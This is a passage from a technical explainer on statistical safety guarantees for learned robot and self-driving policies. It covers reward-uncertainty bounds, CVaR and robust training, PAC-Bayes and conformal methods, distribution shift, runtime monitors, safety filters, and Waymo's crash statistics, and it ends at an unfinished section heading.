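Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the network has learned good features, the sampling has run long enough and the rankings are accurate. The features are the hardest to check. If the network's 64 numbers contain no information about the driver behind, no set of weights can penalize making her brake. None of the sampled rewards will account for her, and because they don't differ on this, the bound will be tight despite the omission. More demonstrations would make it tighter. The paper lists detecting missing features as future work.

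The team had the network redraw scenes from Space Invaders from its 64 numbers, and the player's ship seemed to be missing. They suspect that the numbers do contain the ship and the drawing part leaves it out, but they could not tell from the pictures.

The bound can also miss rare crashes, because the method treats the average features from 100 runs as exact. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100 runs include no crash. The feature for crashes would then be zero, and even an enormous penalty for crashing would not change the policy's estimated reward. A bound that covers crashes has to include the uncertainty from the limited number of runs, which may be much larger than the uncertainty about the reward, as well as the uncertainty about the reward itself.

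### Hedging between rewards

Once developers have a set of likely rewards, they can train a policy that does acceptably under most of them. Brown and Niekum tried this in a small grid by changing one action at a time and keeping whichever change reduced the VaR most. This doesn't scale well, because finding the policy with the best VaR belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. VaR also ignores how bad the rewards beyond its threshold are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy π with the highest value of

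λ × E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[ρ(π, R)]

Here ρ(π, R) is the policy's expected return under reward R, E averages it over the likely rewards, and CVaR averages it over the least favorable fraction 1 − α of them. The user picks λ between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 leaves risk out of the objective, and setting it to 0 counts only the least favorable rewards.

The paper contrasts a car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The same formula can treat them differently. Suppose that going around returns 75 in both cases, and that going straight returns 100 under 90% of the likely rewards. Under the other 10%, going straight returns −100 for the car and 40 for the vacuum cleaner. Going straight has the higher average for both, at 80 and 94. With α = 95% and λ = 0.8, going straight scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−100) = 44 for the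 car, which is below 75, so the car should go around. For the vacuum cleaner it scores 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 40 = 83.2, which is above 75, so the vacuum cleaner should carry on.

Earlier robust methods planned for the worst reward consistent with the demonstrations. A robot using them may avoid red flooring because it might be lava. Brown and colleagues warn that considering only the tail of worst outcomes has a similar effect, as with a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They report that BROIL had better average returns and was more robust than the methods they compared it with.

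CVaR makes the calculation manageable because of a formula by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev:

CVaR_α[X] = the largest value, over all σ, of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)

With this formula, the search for the best policy becomes a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are σ and how often the policy takes each action in each state. The linear program requires a finite list of states and a known model of how the world responds, which robots rarely have. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by adapting ordinary reinforcement learning. After each batch of rollouts, the computer scores them under every sampled reward, which takes more computation but no additional rollouts. It then finds the rewards under which the policy does worst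 and adjusts the network with extra weight on those.

Both versions protect against uncertainty about the reward but not against bad luck in traffic, because ρ(π, R) is again an average over trips. Neither version provides a certificate by itself, because training tunes the policy to one set of sampled rewards, and the policy's CVaR on that set will tend to look too good. The developers can check the CVaR on a fresh set of sampled rewards, which takes only computing time.

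Hedging also depends on the features. The car goes around the unfamiliar object only if some of the likely rewards penalize hitting it, which requires features that distinguish the object from road. If the network represents a mattress with the same 64 numbers as clean asphalt, every sampled reward will give both the same value, and the car will drive straight ahead at any setting of λ.

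## Does a guarantee hold in places the robot has never been?

A confidence bound covers only the population that the test cases came from. Developers who test a car's merging on one slip road can bound its failure probability on that road, in the same kind of traffic. To make a claim about slip roads in general, they have to choose slip roads at random and count each one as a single case, however many merges the car completes there.

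### A thousand trials in ten kitchens

Suppose a company tests a table-clearing robot in ten kitchens, picked at random from all the homes it hopes to serve, and the robot completes 100 trials in each without a failure. If the 1,000 trials were independent, the formula for failure-free records would put the failure probability at no more than 0.3% with 95% confidence. But trials in the same kitchen share its lighting, floor and crockery. For claims about new kitchens, the sample size is therefore ten, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, on the share of kitchens where the robot fails.

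The 100 trials per kitchen do have a use. Call a kitchen bad if the robot fails there more than 5% of the time, and let q be the share of all kitchens that are bad. A bad kitchen produces 100 clean trials with a probability of at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the company will almost certainly notice one if it tests there. The danger is that it never picks one. The chance that all ten kitchens come out clean is at most

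(1 − q + 0.006q)¹⁰

which falls to 5% when q is 26%. More trials in the same ten kitchens would hardly change this limit. With only ten trials per kitchen, however, a bad kitchen could pass up to 60% of the time, and the limit on q would rise to 65%.

Whether to repeat trials in one place depends on what is being claimed. Schnitzer and colleagues distinguish long-run performance in a new place from the outcome of a single run there. A warehouse robot may fail occasionally as long as its average output stays high, so repeated trials in each warehouse are informative. In medicine, a single failure may be unacceptable, and the usual bounds on the next run require a new place for every trial. One trial without failure in each of 1,000 random kitchens would limit the probability of failure on the next run in a new kitchen to 0.3%. The 1,000 trials in ten kitchens limit it only to 26%, because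 the robot might still fail every time in a quarter of all kitchens.

### Paying for the training

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) treat each environment as one sample. An environment here means everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as obstacles, a gust of wind or the object it has to grasp. They assume that the training and future environments are drawn independently from the same unknown population, and that developers can compute the cost of any policy in each training environment, usually by simulation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

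Instead of setting some data aside for a final test, PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") uses all the data for training and adds a charge to the bound. Before seeing any environments, the developers choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies. After training they choose another, P, and the robot picks its policy at random from P. With N environments and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

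average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀. If the developers start with 50 equally likely policies and settle on one, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. With δ = 1%, the last term is then 0.24 for 100 environments and 0.03 for 10,000. The training algorithm minimizes the right-hand side, so it moves P away from P₀ only when this reduces the cost by more than it increases the last term. Unlike a poor prior in a Bayesian analysis, a poor choice of P₀ loosens the bound without making it invalid.

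Majumdar and colleagues tried this on a simulated wheeled robot that used a depth sensor to steer among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A collision counted as a failure, and the robot could use any of 50 steering rules. With 100 training environments, a tighter version of the formula guaranteed a success rate of at least 82.2% at 99% confidence, and the robot succeeded in about 91.3% of 100,000 fresh environments. With 10,000 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4% and the measured rate was 91.7%. A separate test in which the robot collided in nine of 100 fresh environments would also have guaranteed about 82%, but the developers would have needed those 100 in addition to the training environments.

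The guarantee includes a larger penalty for a more flexible policy. When the team let the algorithm adjust ten steering parameters freely, again using 100 environments, the success rate rose to 92.5% but the guarantee fell to 77.6%. They also trained a policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guarantee of 88.6%, and it completed 18 of 20 real flights. That result is consistent with the guarantee, but at 95% confidence it is also consistent with a success rate of 72%. The guarantee covered only the simulated courses, not the netted area where the drone flew.

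Like most of the earlier bounds, this one limits an average, so a household robot with an average cost of 0.18 might fail every time in 18% of kitchens.

### How many kitchens meet the standard?

The owner of a new kitchen would rather know how likely the robot is to work well there. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with probabilistic guarantees of this kind, for several definitions of safety and for environments the robot did not see in training. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, that analysis treats the policy's performance in each sampled environment as known exactly. A company can only estimate its robot's success rate in a kitchen from trials, so Schnitzer and colleagues' method also allows for error in those estimates.

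The developers first choose a floor, such as a 90% success rate. In each of n randomly chosen tasks (here, kitchens), they compute a lower bound on the success rate that is wrong with a probability of at most η. Let k be the number of tasks whose bound falls below the floor. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of all tasks that meet the floor is at least 1 − ε, where ε solves

Pr(Bin(n − k, 1 − η) ≥ K) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr(Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K)

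Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. The left side accounts for bad luck in the trials, using the probability that at least K of the passing tasks have correct bounds. The right side accounts for bad luck in the choice of tasks. A computer tries every possible K and keeps the best result, and dividing δ by n + 1 corrects for this selection.

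Schnitzer and colleagues set η to 0.01% and δ to 1%. With these values, even if every sampled task passes, the formula certifies only about 80% of all tasks from a sample of 50, and about 93% from a sample of 200. Running more trials per task can help a task meet the floor, but it cannot raise these maximums.

The experiments used 50 to 200 tasks with 100 to 1,000 rollouts each. The tasks included walking with simulated bodies of different weights and sizes, and visiting colored zones in a required order. The certified share never exceeded the share measured in 10 million rollouts on each type of problem. In a grid world with two slippery bridges, the certificates correctly showed that the longer route, which crossed the less slippery bridge, was safer. Two hundred tasks are easy to run in a simulator, but testing in 200 randomly chosen kitchens would require access to 200 homes.

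### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal methods rely on how a new error ranks among past ones. Suppose a car has recorded how far off its predictions of pedestrians' positions were in 99 cases. If those cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the next error has at most a 1% chance of being the largest. A safety margin as wide as the largest recorded error therefore has at least a 99% chance of covering the next error, and the developers need no model of the errors.

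*Conformal Policy Control* applies the idea to the choice of a policy. The developers have an old policy π₀, which is known to keep some kind of harm below a limit, and a new policy π, which may not. The method combines them by capping how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the old one would:

capped policy(a|s) ∝ min(π(a|s), c × π₀(a|s))

In the earlier merging example, the old policy accelerates 20% of the time and the new one 60%. With c = 1.5, the cap lowers the figure for accelerating from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves braking at 0.4. After rescaling the two to add up to 1, the car accelerates 43% of the time. With c = 3 the cap has no effect, and with c = 0.5 the car drives exactly like the old policy.

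To choose c, the algorithm starts with the most cautious value and raises it in steps. At each step, it reweights the recorded cases to match the capped policy, as in off-policy evaluation, and adds the next case as if the worst were certain to happen in it. If each case either causes harm (1) or does not (0), the requirement is

w_next + Σ wᵢ × harmᵢ ≤ limit

where all the weights add up to 1. The algorithm keeps the last value of c before the sum exceeds the limit. When the policy hasn't changed, the weights are equal, and n harmless cases give a sum of 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1% then takes 99 harmless cases. The high-confidence bound needed 299 for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence.

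The conformal method needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker in one respect. It limits the average harm over all the data sets that developers might have collected, whereas a high-confidence bound limits how often the resulting policy exceeds the allowed harm rate. Suppose 1,000 companies each use their own data. A 1% limit on average harm would allow ten of them to deploy a policy that causes harm on every trip, if the other 990 policies never did. By Markov's inequality, up to 200 companies could instead have a harm rate of 5%. A high-confidence guarantee with δ = 5% would allow at most 50 companies on average to exceed 1%, but they could exceed it by any amount, so average harm could be almost 6%.

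*Conformal Policy Control* points out that neither guarantee is always stricter. A regulator who cares about total harm across many independent deployments could reasonably accept a guarantee that holds on average. A company that installs one policy in its whole fleet has only one draw of the data, so it has more reason to want high confidence in that policy.

The paper also contrasts certifying a policy with regulating one. A Seldonian algorithm certifies a policy by testing it, and returns no policy if the test fails. Conformal policy control regulates a policy that somebody else may have trained, by changing its behavior as it runs. The computer draws an action from the new policy and draws again if it rejects the first. In the merging example with c = 1.5, it would reject half of the draws to accelerate and none of the draws to brake. When data are scarce, the car behaves more like the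 old policy, so the developers still get a usable policy, but they must already have one that meets the limit.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial problem modeled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the problem. The method held this share to the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because fewer attempts were wasted. Another experiment, on choosing which data to learn from, used a limit of 20%. These limits are far above any acceptable crash rate, and neither experiment involved a robot. The formal guarantee also adds a term for how much c would change if one recorded case were different. The version used in practice estimates its weights because exact ones would take too long to compute.

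### When the new places are different

All of these guarantees assume that the new places come from the same population as the old ones. Suppose the company chose its ten kitchens from city apartments and then sells the robot to people in farmhouses. A farmhouse kitchen is not a random draw from the tested population, so the PAC-Bayes bound on average cost and the certified share of tasks don't apply to it. The conformal argument also fails, because a farmhouse may be far more likely than one in 100 to produce the largest error. The calculations still give the same numbers, so they don't reveal that the guarantees have failed.

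The guarantee still holds in a weaker form if most customers are like the old ones. If nine in ten live in apartments and one in ten in a farmhouse, the upper limit on the share of kitchens where the robot fails rises from 26% to 33%, even if it fails in every farmhouse. If all the new customers live in farmhouses, the old trials give no limit.

Schnitzer and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. *Conformal Policy Control* corrects for changes that the new policy makes to the robot's actions, but it assumes that the situations the robot meets stay the same. If those situations change, the developers may have to recalibrate the method or accept a gap in the guarantee.

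If the developers know how the population has changed, they can reweight the test results to match the new population. Suppose 20 of the 200 kitchens in a test (10%) had gas stoves, compared with 50% of kitchens in the city where the robot will work next. Each gas kitchen then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The estimate depends heavily on the 20 gas kitchens, and by a standard measure (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 200 kitchens give only as much information as about 72 equally weighted ones.

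This restores the guarantee only if stoves are the only relevant difference and the company knows both percentages. For a robot that sees through a camera, the differences between two cities include lighting, clutter and the shapes of cups, and nobody knows how much more common each possible image has become. Developers can estimate these ratios from data, but *Conformal Policy Control* warns that errors in the estimates void the guarantee. The paper's own method avoids this problem because a computer can calculate how likely each of the method's policies is to choose an action.

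**Allowing for the worst nearby population.** Majumdar and colleagues instead ask for a bound that holds for every population within a chosen KL divergence of the old one. If the average cost in the old population is at most m, the average cost in the new one is at most the largest m′ that satisfies

m′ ln(m′/m) + (1 − m′) ln((1 − m′)/(1 − m)) ≤ the chosen divergence

The test used obstacles that were on average 0.11 meters larger in the new environments than in the training ones, a difference of 41% of the robot's radius. The divergence between the two populations of environments was about 0.08. The table shows the results with 5,000 training environments.

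| Guarantee | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old population only | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Every population within the chosen divergence | 19.7% | 8.2% on the larger obstacles |
| New population, after training on it directly | 11.0% | 7.9% |

Extending the guarantee to cover shifted environments nearly tripled the upper bound on the collision rate, although the tested shift increased actual collisions much less. More training data would not remove most of the increase in the bound. For a policy that collides in 5.4% of the original environments, the formula gives a bound of about 17% even when the developers know the 5.4% rate exactly.

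For rare crashes, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. If a car crashed in exactly one merge out of 100,000 in the old population, the same divergence would allow a crash rate of 1.3% in the new one, because a small change in the population could consist entirely of situations in which the car crashes. The developers also have to choose the divergence without having seen the new population. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had designed both sets of obstacles. If the new population includes anything that could never have occurred in the old one, the divergence is infinite and the method gives no useful bound.

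**Monitoring the robot as it works.** A runtime monitor looks for signs that conditions have changed or that the robot is about to fail. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends monitors based on conformal martingales, which work like the gambler's account for comparing two policies. The monitor scores how unusual each new kitchen looks. If nothing has changed, each new kitchen has an even chance of being more unusual than half of those before it. The monitor bets that it will be, and raises an alarm if its balance reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

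If every farmhouse looks more unusual than the typical apartment, a stake of 0.5 sets off the alarm after eight farmhouses. If only 60% of them do, the monitor has to make smaller bets, and the alarm takes about 150 farmhouses on average. Until the alarm, the robot works without a valid guarantee. Afterward, the company knows that the population has changed but still has to run new trials to measure how often the robot fails there.

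A monitor can also make the robot stop as soon as one scene looks too strange. If the threshold is the most unusual score from 99 familiar kitchens, the robot will stop needlessly in at most 1% of new kitchens of the same kind. But it may still carry on in an ordinary-looking kitchen with a glass table it can't see. To limit missed failures in the same way as false alarms, the developers would need 99 recorded failures and a threshold low enough to catch them all. After 1,000 clean trials they have none, and failures they caused on purpose in apartments might look different from those in farmhouses.

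Stopping also has to be safe. A kitchen robot can usually put down the plate and wait for help, but a car that gets an alarm halfway through a merge needs a separate policy for getting out of traffic, which the developers also have to test.

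## Would it be better to train for the worst cases?

Testing a policy shows how dangerous it is but doesn't make it safer. If developers train only for the highest expected return, they may keep producing candidates like the taxi company's policy A, which crashes once in 1,000 trips, and a strict test will keep rejecting them. They can instead change the training objective or correct the policy's actions while the car drives.

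### Limits on average cost

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. A constrained one adds a cost Cₜ at each step and a limit d on the total. The algorithm looks for the policy that

maximizes E[Σ γᵗRₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ d

Several costs can each have their own limit, which suits Koopman's separate minimum standards. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that a realistic driving system may have to meet more than 200 requirements, and that combining them all in one reward is hard.

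Training algorithms commonly enforce a limit on a cost, such as crashes, by subtracting λ times the cost from the return. They raise λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lower it while the policy is below the limit. Suppose the taxi company leaves the crash penalty out of the reward, so that a trip with a crash returns 0, and allows one crash in 2,000 trips. Policy A then averages 99.9 but crashes twice as often as allowed, while policy B averages 95 and never crashes. The best mixture within the limit uses A on half of the trips and averages 97.45. The matching λ is 4,900, which is also the crash penalty at which A and B have equal averages. A limit on crashes therefore implies a crash penalty, but the company can set the limit without knowing that penalty.

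But the constraint is also an average. Suppose the cost measures how badly a trip harms someone, and the limit is an average of 1 per trip. A policy that gives every passenger a jolt with a cost of 1 meets the limit, and so does one that harms nobody on 999 of every 1,000 trips but causes a cost of 1,000 on the other. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the standard problem "risk-neutral" and instead limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost. At the 99% level, this is the average cost of the worst 1% of trips, which is 1 for the policy with the jolts and 100 for the other.

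Limiting the average cost is right if the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, because the average is then the probability of failure. Berducci and Grosu use this kind of cost but discount it, so later failures count for less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.37. A policy that crashed at that step on 0.2% of trips would appear to crash on 0.07% and pass a limit of 0.1%.

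### Learning from the worst rollouts

CVaR training aims for the highest average return over the worst share of rollouts. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to do this by trial and error. The computer runs the current policy N times, sorts the returns and finds v, the return at the value at risk (VaR). It then changes the network's numbers in the direction

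1/((1 − α)N) × Σ (Gᵢ − v) × ∇ log P(actions in rollout i)

where the sum covers only rollouts with a return Gᵢ of v or less. The last factor is the direction that would make the actions in that rollout more likely. Since Gᵢ − v is never positive, the algorithm makes those actions less likely, especially in the very worst rollouts. Tamar and colleagues show that ordinary training on the worst rollouts, without subtracting v, can produce arbitrarily large errors.

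They tested the method on Tetris, with 16 points for clearing four lines at once and 1 for a single line. It had a lower average score than ordinary training but better results in the worst 5% of games. Its policy left fewer deep gaps, which can earn many points once filled but make the stack dangerously high.

At the 99% level, the algorithm learns from only the worst one in every hundred rollouts. If the taxi company runs policy A for 400 trips before each adjustment, only the worst four count. There is a 67% chance that none of the 400 trips ends in a crash. In that case, the four worst returns are all 100, the same as v, so every term in the sum is zero and the policy doesn't change.

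The method can also ignore successful strategies. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In the paper's maze, an agent gets 16 points for reaching a goal and loses a point per step, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in one run out of five and, when present, takes away an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard and gives the best results in the worst 5% of runs.

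Under standard CVaR training, the agent never learned to take the long path. It took that path by chance in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never used them. Soon, in nearly all the worst runs, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal and scored −32. Because these returns were identical, the updates fell to zero. *Return Capping* (2025) points out that never reaching the goal has a better CVaR than taking the short path. With Greenberg and colleagues' numbers, the guard's fee averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of runs on the short path.

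Greenberg and colleagues solved the maze with two changes. Their algorithm starts by learning from all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also makes bad conditions, such as expensive guards, more common in the simulator. The agent learned the short path when they used only the first change, and it still did not learn the long path when they used only the second. The method therefore requires some control over the training conditions.

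*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) still lists wasted data and vanishing updates as limitations of standard CVaR training. It adds a second way of estimating the tail that learns from every rollout. *Return Capping* also uses every rollout, by treating any return above the VaR as equal to the VaR.

Greenberg and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated car that had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without a collision. The driver made 20 random choices, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency stop, so about one run in 26 included one. At the 99% level, the CVaR of the cost was 28% lower than with the methods they compared it with. The car kept a longer distance and avoided the rare crashes that occurred after ordinary training, but it lost some of the reward for staying close. Standard CVaR training did worse than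 ordinary training even on CVaR, which it was supposed to improve.

CVaR can also guide a planner, which chooses each action by simulating what may follow. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) includes a simulated task in which dangerous zones had random rewards that averaged zero, so the average cost did not penalize entering them. Planning with the CVaR of each immediate cost instead of the average reduced the paper's measure of tail cost by 97%.

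### Training against the worst model

Robust training allows for errors in the model of the world. The developers choose a set of possible models, and the algorithm looks for the policy whose expected return is highest under the worst of them:

maximize over π: the smallest E_P[return] for any model P in the set

Suppose the merging car can take a short gap after six seconds or a wide one after 12. A safe merge returns 14 in the short gap and 8 in the wide one, and a crash lowers either return by 1,020. The wide gap has no chance of a crash under any of the models. If the short gap's crash probability is at most 0.5% under the models, it returns at least 8.9 on average, so the car takes it. If the probability can be as high as 1%, the short gap's worst-case average return is 3.8, so the car waits.

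Suppose the developers add a model in which 10% of merges crash in either kind of gap. The worst-case returns for merging become −88 and −94, so the car does better by waiting on the slip road for a minute, with a return of −60. A large set of models makes the car overly cautious because one pessimistic model can rule out an action, however unlikely that model is.

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) call robust methods that plan for the worst case at every step "very conservative". They show that CVaR is equivalent to a milder method, where a single budget covers the errors at all steps of a rollout. At the 99% level, that budget is a factor of 100.

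For example, suppose a crash requires two mistakes in a row by other drivers, each with a chance of one in 1,000. The true crash probability is one in a million, and the shared budget raises it to at most one in 10,000. If each step could separately be wrong by a factor of 100, each mistake could have a chance of one in 10, and the crash probability could reach one in 100.

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used this connection to train a four-legged robot. Their algorithm maximizes the expected return while also raising the average of the worst returns. They tested it in eight simulated settings that differed from training in, for example, terrain, contacts and sensor noise. The policy had nearly twice the average and tail performance of an ordinary policy with the same training. In the training environment,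 a version that focused on the worst quarter of returns learned more slowly than the ordinary policy but ended with about the same average return.

Zeng and Dixit warn, however, that a policy cautious enough for rocky ground may be too slow on flat ground. They therefore train several policies with different levels of caution, and the robot tries them and settles on the best one within two minutes. It chooses by average return, so it can again overlook rare disasters. Trying bolder policies may be acceptable for a small robot that can fall without much harm, but not for a car.

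### Filters that overrule the policy

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would break a rule. Engineers can often prove that a robot that starts in a safe state will stay safe as long as the filter's assumptions hold. Such a proof covers every case within those assumptions, however rare, and has no δ.

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a car could get into, given limits on what it and the surrounding vehicles can do. Engineers can use it for formal verification before deployment, to prove that no reachable state is a collision. The reverse calculation finds the states from which a collision is unavoidable. A filter can use this to let the policy drive until the car is about to enter one of those states, then brake or steer away. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as variables are added, because a grid with 100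 values for each of six variables has a trillion points.

A control barrier function avoids listing the states. The engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive whenever the robot is safe, and in a simple version the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −κh, with κ > 0

Suppose a slow robot is approaching a wall, h is its distance from the wall minus half a meter, and κ is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 meters per second when h is 2 meters, but at only 0.1 meters per second when h is 0.1 meters. The allowed speed falls to zero with h, so the robot never gets closer than half a meter. If the policy chooses a faster approach, the filter substitutes the action closest to the policy's choice that meets the condition. A car cannot change its speed instantly, so its h would also have to include the braking distance.

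Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets similar rules for traffic. A car must stay at least this far behind the one in front:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the car in front and t is the response time. During that time the car may accelerate at up to a, and afterward it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front.

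At 30 meters per second for both cars, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 (in meters per second squared), the distance is 79 meters. If the car behind can also brake at 8, the distance falls to 19 meters. A cautious assumption about the brakes can therefore make the gap four times as long, and in heavy traffic other drivers will move into it. Even 79 meters may be too short if the car in front hits a parked truck, because the crash will stop it faster than any brakes could. The rule also can't protect a car whose sensors fail to detect the one in front.

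A robot in a crowd cannot predict exactly where everyone will move. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, therefore apply CVaR to the barrier condition, which limits the probability of breaking it. Let H be dh/dt + κh, which the simple filter keeps at zero or above. If H follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, its average over the worst 5% of cases is at least zero when

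μ ≥ 2.06σ

The chance of breaking the condition at that moment is then about 2%. Each obstacle can have several bell curves. A pedestrian, for example, can have one for walking on and one for turning back. The filter applies the condition to each curve.

Wang and colleagues warn that a fixed level of caution works badly in dense crowds. A strict setting can make the robot too cautious or leave it no action that the filter allows, while a loose one makes it faster but less safe. Adding a filter to a finished policy can also make the robot move inefficiently, because the policy never learned to work with it. They therefore train the policy and the filter together, so that the network learns how cautious the filter should be in each situation. They report that this method had the best overall safety and generalization of those they compared, in tests that covered several crowd densities and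 two kinds of conditions that differed from training. The method's guarantee still depends on obstacles moving as the statistical model predicts.

### When caution causes harm

The main objection to all these methods is that caution can itself be dangerous. A car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind, and one that stops at the end of a slip road has to join fast traffic from a standstill. Suppose a filter prevents nine in ten of policy A's crashes but brakes hard for no reason on one trip in ten. If one in 100 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, over 1,000 trips the filter prevents 0.9 crashes and causes one.

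Defenders of these methods can reply that the developers have defined failure too narrowly. If a rear-end collision counts as a crash, CVaR training and cost constraints both penalize needless braking. A filter whose rule covers only the gap ahead does not penalize it, so developers need to test the car with the filter running and count every crash. In the example, cutting needless stops to one trip in 50 would lower the crashes they cause to 0.2 per 1,000 trips, and the filter would be worth having.

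Some excessive caution also comes from poor training and does not improve safety. Greenberg and colleagues trained policies to allocate computer servers to handle rare surges in demand. The policy trained with standard CVaR kept eight servers running all the time. The policy trained with their improved method normally used five, added more during a surge, and did better both in the worst cases and on average.

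Delay is harder to deal with, because a slow trip is a drawback even if nobody gets hurt. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which trains cars to cross intersections, measures average speed and a "frozen rate" alongside collisions. Developers can use these figures to spot a car that avoids crashes by hardly moving, but they still have to decide how much delay to accept for each crash avoided.

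### Why the result still needs a test

Training for the worst cases changes which policy the developers get, but their CVaR figure is still only an estimate. If a batch contains no crash, policy A still looks perfect. Training also favors policies that happened to do well in the recorded rollouts, which makes the estimate more optimistic.

The algorithm may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues said their method would find the policy with the best CVaR, and later researchers built on it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a small counterexample in which the method reported a CVaR return of 100 for actions whose true value was 0. At each step, the method divides the worst share of outcomes among the possible next states. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that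 these divisions may not combine into one worst share of whole rollouts. The reported value can then be higher than the true one, but never lower. This error does not affect the equivalence between CVaR and a budget of model errors.

Developers can get a confidence bound by testing the finished policy on fresh rollouts. The certificates of Schnitzer and colleagues work the same way whether training optimized the average, the CVaR or the worst case. Better training makes a policy more likely to pass. Showing a crash rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence requires 2,995 crash-free trips. Policy A has only a 5% chance of completing them, while a policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips has a 97% chance.

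## Is it enough for driverless cars to crash less than the average driver?

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven much farther than the test fleets of 2016. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

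### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company's analysis counts a crash as serious if anyone involved was seriously injured or killed, regardless of who was at fault. Its benchmark for human drivers is the number of police-reported crashes per mile driven in the same counties. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

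The published rates imply that Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. In its previous update, which covered just over 220 million miles to the end of March, Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction. That also implies three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50, so Waymo's cars seem to have had no serious crashes in the latest 51 million miles.

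Three crashes are enough to show a large reduction because the benchmark is much higher. At 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. The evidence for single cities is weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where its cars had no serious crashes, but the three results are not equally convincing. The last column of the table gives the smallest reduction that fits each count at 95% confidence.

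| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Serious crashes of Waymo's cars | Reduction of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 87% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 32.6 | 2 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0 | 70% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 16% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | none (up to 58% more) |

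Human drivers would have a 15% chance of covering Waymo's distance in Atlanta without a serious crash.

Crashes with any reported injury are more common. Waymo's cars had about 183, 82% fewer than the about 1,024 that human drivers would have had. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. These figures show no sign that the cars protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians, the risk in Goodall's example.

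Some serious crashes may be missing, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. Even with six serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 90%. The average also combines every version of the software since the service began.

### An independent count

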